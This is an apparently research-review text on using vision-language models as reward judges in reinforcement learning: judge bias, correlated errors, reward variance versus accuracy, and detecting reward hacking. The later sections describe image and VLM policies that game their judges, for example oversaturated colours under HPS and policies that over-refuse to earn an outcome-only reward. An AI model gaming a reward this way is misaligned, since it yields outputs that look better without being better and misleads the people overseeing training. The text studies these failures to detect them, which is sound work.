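A judge may also favour models from its own family. To test this, the team compares the judge's scores with human ratings for outputs from related and unrelated models. The judge is biased if it overrates related models more than unrelated ones, relative to the human ratings. The same comparison can show whether the judge favours unrelated models that make the same mistakes it does. The team checks whether the judge overrates models more when their errors match its own more often.

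Rewriting the outputs may help if a judge favours outputs in a style similar to its own, but not if the judge and the policy make the same errors, because the judge will still accept those errors after rewriting.

Judges don't always favor models from their own family. In *MEMLENS*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-235B to mark answers from 27 VLMs to questions about long, illustrated conversations. The 27 included several Qwen models, one of which was the judge itself. A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked answers again and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.93. If about half the answers were correct, this means the two judges gave the same mark 96% or 97% of the time.

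This makes it unlikely that the judge had a preference that affected the overall results and that GPT-5.4-mini didn't share. The judge also didn't rank itself first. With the shortest conversations, its own answers scored 48.3%, behind Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, although another Qwen model scored highest, at 58.7%. An overall kappa could still hide a modest preference if most of the disagreements concerned Qwen answers. Comparing each judge's pass rate for Qwen answers with its pass rate for the others would test for this. The questions also have definite answers, so the result may not apply to judging whether a picture is beautiful.

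Two studies of text-only language models suggest that when comparing models, the similarity of their mistakes matters more than which company developed them. *Great Models Think Alike* (2025) found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after accounting for accuracy, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but large, accurate models from different developers also shared many. Neither study measured VLMs scoring images or agent runs, so the figures can't be applied directly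 to VLM reward judges.

Judges with different names can also share a language model. A VLM usually consists of an image encoder connected to a language model, which developers often take from someone else. InternVL3.5-8B and MiniCPM-V4.5-8B come from different organisations, but both use Qwen3-8B, as does Qwen3-VL-8B. These are three of the five open judges in VIABLE, and their biases differed considerably. Qwen3-VL chose the longer answer in 30% of pairs, InternVL in 67% and MiniCPM in 80%, so later training evidently matters too. A shared language model is a reason to test two judges for common errors, but it doesn't show that they have them.

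Judges can also acquire the same errors from their training data. Sun and colleagues trained their open judges on verdicts that several strong VLMs agreed on. This filters out one-off mistakes but keeps any mistake that all of those VLMs made.

### What agreement between judges can prove

Suppose two judges each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make identical errors, they agree on every item.

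| Errors | Agree | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 64% | 4% |
| Identical | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The identical judges always agree, but they are less useful as a pair. Their verdict is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than one judge alone. When the independent judges agree, their verdict is right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time.

Agreement alone can't show whether two judges are accurate or share the same errors. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time and err independently agree on about 90% of items, but so do two judges who are each right 80% of the time and make the same mistake on 15% of items. Telling these pairs apart requires items with known correct verdicts.

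Low agreement between judges proves that there is a problem, although high agreement doesn't rule one out. Whenever two pass-or-fail verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong, so if two judges disagree on 32% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 32%.

Sun and colleagues found an average kappa of about 0.71 between pairs of top judges of computer-using agents. If this figure comes from their full set, where the leading judges are right about 89% of the time, two judges would agree on roughly 86% of runs and both be wrong on 3% or 4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 1%.

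The judges' mistakes were far too similar for voting to remove many of them. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much to run. If their errors had been independent, the vote should have gained six or seven points on either the full set or the hard subset.

Sun and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would reach 99% if someone could always pick a judge with the correct verdict. They conclude that the pool nearly always contains the right answer but that voting can't identify it. However, the 99% figure is weaker evidence of the judges' combined knowledge than it seems. A judge that passed every run and another that failed every run would reach 100% by the same calculation, since one of them is always right. A pool of strict and lenient judges partly resembles this pair.

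These results also matter for selecting judges, because two judges can agree closely by making the same errors. Suppose a team tests three judges, each right 80% of the time, and two make identical errors while the third makes independent ones. If the team treats agreement as confirmation and keeps the two judges whose scores correlate most with each other, it will keep the identical pair and discard the only judge that adds information.

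Choosing judges for their low correlation with each other is no safer, because low correlation may only mean that one judge is poor. A judge that is right 55% of the time would agree with an independent judge that is right 80% of the time on only 53% of items. The team should first require adequate agreement with human ratings, then choose judges that are seldom wrong on the same items.

### Three judges and 300 videos

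In *EgoForge*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine in detail how far judges agree in a training setup. They trained a model to generate first-person videos from an instruction, such as pouring coffee, and a single image, with the option of a second image showing the scene from another viewpoint. Part of the reward came from GPT-5.5, which scored how well each video achieved the goal, preserved the surroundings and followed a plausible sequence of events. Another part measured visual quality, partly by automatic comparison with real video.

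Shen and colleagues generated six videos for each of 50 conditions to test the judge. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B scored the same frames with the same prompts.

The two closed judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, agreed most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83. Qwen3-VL's scores correlated at 0.78 with GPT-5.5's and at 0.76 with Gemini's. Pearson correlations were 0.02 lower for every pair.

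The intraclass correlation was 0.60 for a single judge and 0.82 for the mean of all three. The higher figure isn't additional evidence of agreement, because it follows from the lower one. For *k* judges with a single-judge reliability of *r*, the reliability of their mean is:

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] = (3 × 0.60) / (1 + 2 × 0.60) = 0.82

With ten such judges, the reliability of the average score would be 0.94. The calculation treats anything the judges share as signal, including a shared bias, so averaging can give a very reliable score that is consistently wrong.

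The single-judge figure of 0.60 is lower than the correlations because this version of the intraclass correlation also falls when judges use different parts of the scale. Those differences matter little here because the training method normalises rewards within each condition. But the correlations pool videos from all 50 conditions, so they may overstate how well the judges agree on which of a condition's six videos is best.

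Shen and colleagues report that all three judges picked the same best video in 81.4% of conditions. But with 50 conditions, that share would have to be a multiple of 2%, so the figure must come from a different calculation or be an error. It is therefore weak evidence that the judges agree.

The reward also correlated with ratings from a study in which 20 people scored videos from several models. Spearman's correlation was 0.79 for achieving the goal, 0.76 for visual fidelity, 0.73 for stable surroundings and 0.71 for smooth motion. It was 0.80 between the total reward and the overall human rating. Some models in the study were much better than others, which probably raised these correlations.

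Comparing these figures with the correlations between judges suggests that the judges may agree with each other partly because they share errors. If two judges each correlated with human ratings at 0.80 and their errors were unrelated, they would correlate with each other at about 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. GPT-5.5 and Gemini correlated at 0.83. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, the human ratings contain some noise, and nobody reported Gemini's correlation with people.

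Shen and colleagues tested whether a static video that simply repeated an image of the completed task could earn a high reward. It scored 0.82 for matching the target but only 0.21 for a plausible sequence of events. Its total was 0.44, well below the generated videos' median of 0.68, so the shortcut scored well on one component of the reward but not overall.

Finally, they repeated the training with Qwen3-VL as the judge. The table shows two automatic measures. FVD measures the distance between generated and real videos, so lower is better, and the DINO score measures visual similarity, so higher is better.

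| Version | FVD | DINO score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 218.72 | 58.92 |
| Trained with Qwen3-VL | 187.9 | 60.8 |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 182.25 | 61.25 |

The open judge produced more than 80% of the improvement on both measures. In a control run, Shen and colleagues assigned GPT-5.5's rewards to the wrong videos, and FVD rose to 229.55. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the gains. FVD is weaker evidence here than the DINO score because FVD also contributes to the visual-quality part of the reward.

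Replacing GPT-5.5 with Qwen3-VL as the judge shows that the method doesn't depend on GPT-5.5, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share. Human ratings are a more independent check. People rated the model trained with GPT-5.5 higher than the version before reinforcement learning on all four reported qualities, and its score for following the instruction rose from 3.94 to 4.75 out of 5. They didn't rate the model trained with Qwen3-VL, so only automatic measures support its improvement.

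## Does closer agreement with people make a better reward?

Teams choose judges by their agreement with people because they expect a more accurate judge to train a better policy. A much more accurate judge often does, but small differences in accuracy are a poor guide. A judge can rank outputs correctly yet score them so similarly that the policy learns slowly. It can make few errors overall but misjudge failures that the policy can easily produce. Its accuracy may also have been measured on outputs unlike the policy's.

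### Accurate but flat

Suppose four images for one prompt deserve scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One judge scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, which puts all six pairs in the right order. A second judge gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which swaps the middle two and lowers its pairwise accuracy to 83%. In the simplest kind of training, the policy starts with all four images equally likely and adjusts the probability of each in proportion to how far its reward lies from the mean. True quality then rises 160 times as fast at first with the second judge, because its scores are much further apart.

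Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general result of this kind for text models. They measure the spread of scores by the reward variance:

Var(*x*) = E[(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r̄*(*x*))²]

Here *y* is an output that the policy generates for prompt *x*, *r* is its reward, and *r̄* is the policy's average reward for that prompt. The variance is 0.00000125 for the first judge in the example and 0.05 for the second. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them, so a judge can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

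In their first theorem, *V* is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. The minimum applies to raising true quality as well as the judge's score. When the variance is low, the updates start out tiny, and the proof shows that they can't grow quickly.

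The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and an almost entirely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it gives one very good output a much higher reward than all the others, and it can rank the rest in almost any order. The theorem proves that such reward models exist, but not that inaccurate judges usually train policies well.

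Both theorems assume infinitely small training steps and exact updates, while real training estimates each update from a few samples. The second also assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of every output separately, which a neural network can't do.

Standard GRPO also differs from this setting because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the images then get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 under the first judge, and the same values with the middle two swapped under the second, so the first judge is better. Under GRPO, a flat reward is harmful when rounding turns small differences into ties, or when the judge's random errors are larger than the real differences.

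Razin and colleagues also tested the idea on a small language model, with a strong reward model standing in for human preferences. They squeezed the reward model's scores together without changing their order, which made a perfectly accurate but flat reward. They trained policies with RLOO, an algorithm that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. Policies improved more slowly with the flat reward than with reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly.

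After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in true quality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate but have low reward variance, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall.

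Accuracy is enough for selecting among finished outputs, because a perfectly accurate judge always picks the best one, however close its scores are. A judge that selects well may therefore still train a model slowly when its scores are used as the reward.

### Accuracy and ties in a text-only experiment

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy, ties and the resulting policies in the same experiment. They kept the judge model fixed and changed only how it gave its judgments. The study used only text. It trained two small language models to answer open-ended questions in medicine or science, using GRPO to compare eight answers per question. Each answer's reward was the weighted share of checklist items it satisfied.

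The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Combining two policies, two judges and two fields produced eight settings. A held-out judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored every trained policy on two test sets, which gave 16 comparisons per change.

In the standard procedure, the judge assessed one checklist item at a time, writing a short critique and then "true" or "false". The researchers tested four changes: replacing the verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, moving the critique after the verdict, removing the critique, and having the judge assess all the items in one call. The table compares three of these changes with the standard procedure. The exception is the accuracy figure for "Verdict before critique", which is how often this format was the best of the three critique formats.

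| Change | Judge's accuracy | Tied pairs of answers | Policy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating instead of true/false | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the small judge, lower in all 4 with the large one | Fewer in 8 of 8 settings | Higher in 10 of 16 |
| Verdict before critique | Best in 5 of 8 settings | More in 6 of 8 | Higher in 12 of 16, equal in 2 |
| All items in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 | More in 7 of 8 | Lower in 10 of 16 |

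For ratings, the number of ties predicted the outcome better than accuracy did. With the large judge, ratings led to higher policy scores in seven of eight comparisons, although accuracy fell in every setting. With the small judge, accuracy mostly rose, but ratings led to higher policy scores in only three of eight comparisons.

Policy scores were higher in all eight comparisons when the small judge wrote its verdict before its critique, even though the share of tied pairs rose in all four settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a faulty critique can lead it to a wrong verdict.

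In one setting, removing the critique from the large judge's answers raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%. The share of groups in which all eight answers got the same reward rose from 6% to 39%. The policy's test scores hardly changed, going from 0.261 to 0.262 and from 0.321 to 0.323.

Assessing all the items at once usually both reduced accuracy and increased ties, so the weaker policies don't show which change mattered. The small judge also passed more items in this format, especially those near the start and middle of the list.

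Neither accuracy, the number of ties, nor stability consistently predicted the gain. Ratings were more repeatable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings and varied less when the judge received stricter or more permissive instructions. But verdicts without a critique, the most repeatable of the three critique formats, seldom produced the best policy.

These results can't support a precise ranking of the procedures. Even with the large judge, ratings raised policy scores by only about 0.01 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, and many differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The reference verdicts came from three stronger models, not people, and one of those models also scored the trained policies. Ratings got partial credit for near misses in the accuracy measure, while wrong true/false verdicts got none, so the accuracy figures for the two are not strictly comparable,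 and neither are the stability figures.

In another test, a larger policy with seven billion parameters did better with ratings on three of four test sets. Assessing all the items together improved results on two of the sets and worsened them on the other two.

### A trained judge for image editing

The link between accuracy and policy gain was clearer in Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), *EditScore*. They collected 3,072 pairs of edited images covering 13 kinds of edit, and two experts discussed each ranking until they agreed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight VLM, on edits that GPT-4.1 had scored. They then used Flow-GRPO to train the image editor OmniGen2 with rewards from different judges. The last two columns show the editor's overall scores on two editing benchmarks.

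| Training judge | Pairwise accuracy, overall quality | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 6.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore-7B, average of four scores | 72.7% | 6.68 | 3.63 |

Judges that were much more accurate trained editors that scored much higher on GEdit-Bench, but EditScore was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 and trained a slightly weaker editor.

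This accuracy measure also depends partly on how often a judge gives ties. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it scores the better image higher, so a tie counts as an error. That probably explains how Qwen2.5-VL-7B could do worse than guessing. Averaging four scores raised EditScore-7B's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.7%, perhaps partly by breaking ties. The results therefore don't separate the effect of correct ordering from the effect of finer scores.

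Luo and colleagues conclude that even the largest open-source VLMs fail to provide an effective reward for this task. Their scores support this for the 7B model, but less so for the 72B one. The editor trained with Qwen2.5-VL-72B achieved about a third of the gain from training with EditScore on GEdit-Bench and most of it on ImgEdit-Bench, though they also describe its training as unstable. The conclusion doesn't extend to all later open models, since an untuned Qwen3-VL judge produced most of the improvement that GPT-5.5 did as a judge in the EgoForge experiment.

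EditScore was trained on scores from GPT-4.1, which may also have scored the GEdit-Bench results, as it did in another comparison in the paper. If so, those results are not an independent test of EditScore as a reward. A third benchmark, EmuEdit, gives some independent support. The editor's score on CLIP-I, an automatic measure of image similarity, rose from 0.876 to 0.900 after training with EditScore as the reward and fell to 0.871 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

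Luo and colleagues also trained two versions of EditScore on the same images, one with scores from GPT-4.1 and the other with scores from GPT-5. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 63.7% and 63.8%, but the first version's scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53. The editor trained with the first version's scores was slightly better according to both GPT-4.1 (6.38 against 6.29) and GPT-5 (5.83 against 5.77).

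They interpret this as evidence that reward variance can matter more than the annotator's accuracy, in line with Razin and colleagues. The result fits that interpretation but is weak evidence for it. The differences are small, and the comparison doesn't show how much they would vary if the training were repeated. A wider scale should also make no difference by itself if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. It would matter whether the first judge was better at separating edits of the same image, but an overall standard deviation doesn't measure that.

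### False rewards within the policy's reach

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B, given no examples of the task, watched the robot and returned 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs.

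On clips from successful demonstrations, the judge had rewarded 5.3% of the unfinished attempts and recognised only 0.6% of the finished ones. If nine in ten clips were unfinished, it would have been right about 85% of the time. Yet a robot could get more reward by stopping at a stage that the judge mistook for success, such as picking up the nut, than by placing the nut on the peg. Because the judge gave a reward at every time step in this experiment, the robot could also collect the same false reward repeatedly.

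When a judge supplies the reward, the type of error it makes matters more than how often it makes errors. Rewarding failures does more harm than missing successes, because a weak policy has many chances to find the failures that the judge rewards. If the judge misses some successes but rewards others, the policy still gets a correct signal occasionally.

Gumbsch and colleagues used this asymmetry to improve the judge's instructions before training the policy. A second VLM received the current instructions, a demonstration and examples of the judge's errors, and wrote a new version. The researchers scored each version by adding the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejected to 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepted, and they kept the new version if its score was higher. For the simulated tasks, they needed only three demonstrations, which they cut into many shorter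 clips.

| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded, before / after | Finished clips rewarded, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg | 5.3% / 0% | 0.6% / 14.9% |
| Can into container | 26.1% / 0% | 100% / 68.8% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 1.4% / 0% | 33.3% / 6.7% |

With the new instructions, the judge's balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 84% for the can and from 66% to 53% for the square nut. Yet policies trained with those instructions succeeded more often on both tasks. These are the clearest cases here of a judge becoming more useful as a reward despite becoming less accurate by a standard measure.

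For these policies, the judge gave one verdict at the end of each attempt. Across four other simulated tasks, including the first nut task, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success check.

The zero false-positive rates were measured on the same clips the researchers used to choose each instruction, so they are less reassuring than they look. All those clips came from successful demonstrations, so the unfinished ones show a robot on its way to success rather than the strange failures a policy might produce. Some instructions also depend on incidental details. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a green dot near the spout, which might be absent in other settings.

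### Accuracy on the wrong outputs

Razin and colleagues measured how much a judge's accuracy can depend on where the test outputs come from. They trained one reward model only on answers from a standard dataset and another only on answers from the policy they were about to train.

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's answers | 76.2% | 58.7% |
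| The policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The first model would do 13 points better in a test on the dataset, although it was worse at ranking the answers it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

The spread of a judge's scores also depends on the policy. A judge that gives high scores to only one kind of image can't train a generator that almost never produces such images. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for training can differ between policies, and it did in their experiments with public reward models.

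Gumbsch and colleagues may have run into a similar mismatch with RoboReward, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned on a large collection of robot videos. Its rewards didn't lead to consistent success in their simulator, even when they scaled the scores in different ways. They suggest that what the model learned from real robots may not have transferred to simulated ones.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, compared two kinds of test data for visual judges. Their reward is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a new image is better than a reference image. They trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and Seedream 3.0. Human evaluators then scored the generated images out of 100 on whether they contained the main elements of 240 prompts.

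| Judge size | Accuracy, in-domain | Accuracy, out-of-domain | FLUX score | Seedream score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

The in-domain pairs came from the same collection as the judges' training data, though the judges hadn't seen them. The out-of-domain pairs came from public benchmarks. Wu and colleagues conclude that out-of-domain accuracy predicts the final result better than in-domain accuracy does.

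That is true for Seedream, whose scores rise in the same order as out-of-domain accuracy. But FLUX's scores follow the order of in-domain accuracy exactly, including the small drop from the 2-billion-parameter to the 4-billion-parameter judge. Five judges and two generators are too few to establish which accuracy measure better predicts the generator's scores. For both generators, training with a much more accurate judge produced better results, although the larger judges may also have had other advantages.

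### What high reward variance says about hacking

Wu and colleagues also report that larger judges reduce reward hacking, which they measured by the variance of rewards over windows of 1,000 training iterations. With the smallest judges, the variance almost disappeared late in training, while with the 26-billion-parameter judge it stayed high. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator had collapsed into producing similar, high-scoring images, and high variance as a sign that it was still exploring.

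This measure is indirect because rewards can also become uniform when scores saturate, and they can stay varied because the prompts differ in difficulty or the judge's scores are noisy. A varied set of images can still score well because of the judge's errors. In one comparison by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the highest variance at the start of training produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true quality.

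The human ratings support using large judges more strongly than they support the claim about hacking. In text-to-video generation, evaluators preferred the trained model to the original by 28 percentage points (wins minus losses) with the smallest judge and by 49 with the largest. But the smallest judge also improved both image generators in the table. Testing whether it caused more hacking would require comparing its rewards with human ratings at several points in training.

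## How can one tell whether a policy has learned its judge's biases?

A rising reward shows only that the policy's outputs score better with the training judge. To find out whether quality has risen too, a team has to compare the reward with a better measure at several points in training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this comparison for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters, trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences, and then trained each policy against one proxy. The proxy's score kept rising during training, while the gold model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

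They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. This is zero when both give every output the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. With *d* as its square root, the gold score follows the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it learned from. The curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 7.4, and at 54.6 the policy is no better than before training. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, provided the formula still holds that far out.

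Many training methods, including Flow-GRPO, penalise the policy for drifting from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise its gold score. Although a penalty can limit drift, it can't be used to find where quality peaks.

Correcting one known bias doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

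*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for the range past the peak of the true-reward curve, where more proxy reward lowers true reward.

### Comparing gains instead of scores

Outside a simulation there is no gold model, so the usual substitute is a held-out judge. The cross-judge check requires four averages, because the training judge and the held-out judge each score both the base policy and the trained policy.

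| | Base policy | Trained policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Held-out judge A | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Held-out judge B | 0.68 | 0.70 | +0.02 |

Judges A and B both give the trained policy 0.70, which is 0.20 below the training judge's score. The two results differ only when compared with each judge's score for the base policy. Judge A is stricter than the training judge, but its score rises by as much from the base policy to the trained one. Judge B's score barely rises, and only this result suggests that the policy has learned something peculiar to its training judge.

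When the judges use different scales, the team can divide each gain by the standard deviation of that judge's scores for the base policy. If the training judge's average rises from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5 and its standard deviation is 0.6, the gain is 1.0 standard deviations. If the held-out judge's average rises from 62 to 66 out of 100 and its standard deviation is 20, the gain is 0.2 standard deviations. But random errors increase a judge's standard deviation, so a noisy held-out judge makes a real improvement look smaller.

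The team can compare gains from judges that use different scales by dividing each gain by a reference improvement. To measure this improvement, the team has both judges score images from another model that people clearly prefer to the base policy. Suppose that model scores 0.8 points above the base policy with the training judge and 12 points above it with the held-out judge. If the trained policy gains 0.6 points with the training judge and 4 points with the held-out judge, it has achieved 75% of the reference improvement on the first and 33% on the second.

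*Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of text models, repeats the check every 20 training steps with a stronger held-out judge from another model family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its whole curve up or down, so it can't widen the gap between the two curves during training. The study also tracks the share of checklist items that the training judge accepts and the held-out judge rejects. This share depends on how strict the held-out judge is, so it also needs a baseline from the base policy.

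The same caution applies to panels of judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another text-only study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the training judge with the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They first checked the panel's members against human graders in medicine and science, and found agreement similar to that reported between people on comparable benchmarks. But if a rubric item counts as met only when all three models accept it, the panel is stricter than any of its members and would score even a real improvement lower than the training judge does.

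A flat held-out curve can also mean that the held-out judge can't detect the improvement. If training repaired the melted books from the first example but the held-out judge couldn't detect that defect, its score wouldn't change. The team should check for this before training by giving the judge pairs of images that differ only in such defects. If both judges share an error, both scores can rise because of it, and the team may mistake this for real improvement.

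A team can test the whole procedure by planting a bias itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for text that injects known biases into the judge to study how the policy exploits them. For images, a team could add a small bonus for strong colours to the reward in a short trial run. If the held-out judge's curve doesn't separate from the training judge's, the check would probably miss a natural bias of the same size.

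### What the curves look like for an image generator

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B with different rewards and tracked eight automatic measures. The rewards were HPS, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences between images; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to decide whether an image fits its prompt.

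| Reward | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Correct composition, match with the prompt |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | Human-preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores |
| ORM | Its own score | Human-preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores |

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the published curves for HPS stop at 1,200 because the measures began to collapse soon after. A team that tracked only the reward during the first 1,200 steps would have had no warning of the collapse. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but smaller gains.

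Some of the declines may reflect a goal that the reward left out rather than judge bias. A detector rewards the presence of objects but not beauty, which may explain the plainer pictures. Comparing two measures of the same quality is a better test for judge bias. PickScore, like HPS, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, yet it showed no consistent rise when HPS was the reward. VQAScore, like ORM, measures how well an image fits its prompt, and it didn't rise consistently under any reward. The policies had learned to score well on one particular measure, and much of that gain didn't carry over to similar measures.

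The images show what each reward encouraged. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colours, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All the rewards left structural defects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with a sound and a defective image for the same prompt. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs and the defective one higher in 94, which is close to chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. UnifiedReward, a VLM trained to supply rewards, tied in 92 pairs and scored the defective image higher in 24. If any of these models served as a held-out judge for the others, most of the defects would still go unnoticed.

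The same paper's results on WISE, a separate benchmark, complicate its account of decline. Every trained version scored higher than the original Janus-Pro on consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Realism, for example, rose from 0.355 to 0.452 after training with HPS and to 0.475 with ORM. The training prompts and measures differ from those of WISE, so both findings can be true. A policy can therefore improve overall while also learning its judge's preferences, and a few falling curves don't prove that the training has failed.

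### Putting a number on the gap

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that are themselves VLMs. Each policy received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions but refuse risky ones. Simple rules determined the rewards for this task. Qwen3-VL-235B, an evaluator the paper calls the oracle, compared each policy's results with its results before reinforcement learning, when the policy had only learned from examples.

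| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking rate | Share of the trained policy's answers that the oracle classifies as reward hacking |
| Newly rewarded failure rate | The same share, counting only answers that earned more reward than the baseline's answer |
| Reward-oracle gap | Average of the oracle's score for the trained answer minus its score for the baseline's answer, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
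| Worse rate | Share of questions on which the oracle scores the trained answer below the baseline's |

The reward-oracle gap is the gain in the held-out judge's score, as measured in the cross-judge check. Despite its name, it doesn't include the reward. A negative value means that quality has fallen, which indicates reward hacking only if the reward rose at the same time.

One reward scored only the form of the outcome and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The table shows results for the smallest and largest policies on questions with clear labels.

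| Policy and reward | Reward hacking rate | Reward-oracle gap | Worse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, outcome only | 42.6% | −0.98 | – |
| 32 billion parameters, outcome only | 18.3% | −0.64 | 54.9% |
| 2 billion parameters, with reference answer | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 32 billion parameters, with reference answer | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

With the outcome-only reward, the smallest policy's reward rose while the oracle's score fell. The largest policy hacked less often, but more than half of its answers were still worse than before. With the reference answer, the average change was positive at every size, but at least a quarter of the answers still became worse, which the average alone would not show. Ambiguous questions raised the hacking rate further, to 48.1% for the smallest policy under the outcome-only reward.

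In several runs, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had actively created failures, but the comparison doesn't quite establish this. Suppose 40 of 100 answers (40%) are hacks, as are 25 of the 50 answers with increased reward (50%). Hacks are then overrepresented among the answers whose reward went up, but the baseline may already have given hacking answers to the same 25 questions, perhaps in a form that received less reward. To count new failures, the oracle would have to classify the baseline's answers too. The negative reward-oracle gaps are better evidence that training did harm, because they compare the baseline and trained versions directly.

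A test on charts used questions with known answers, so it didn't depend only on a judge's opinion. When the reward covered only the format of the answer, the reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy grew to 1.1 times its starting value. Wherever part of a task has a known answer, comparing reward with accuracy takes little effort, and the result is hard to dispute.

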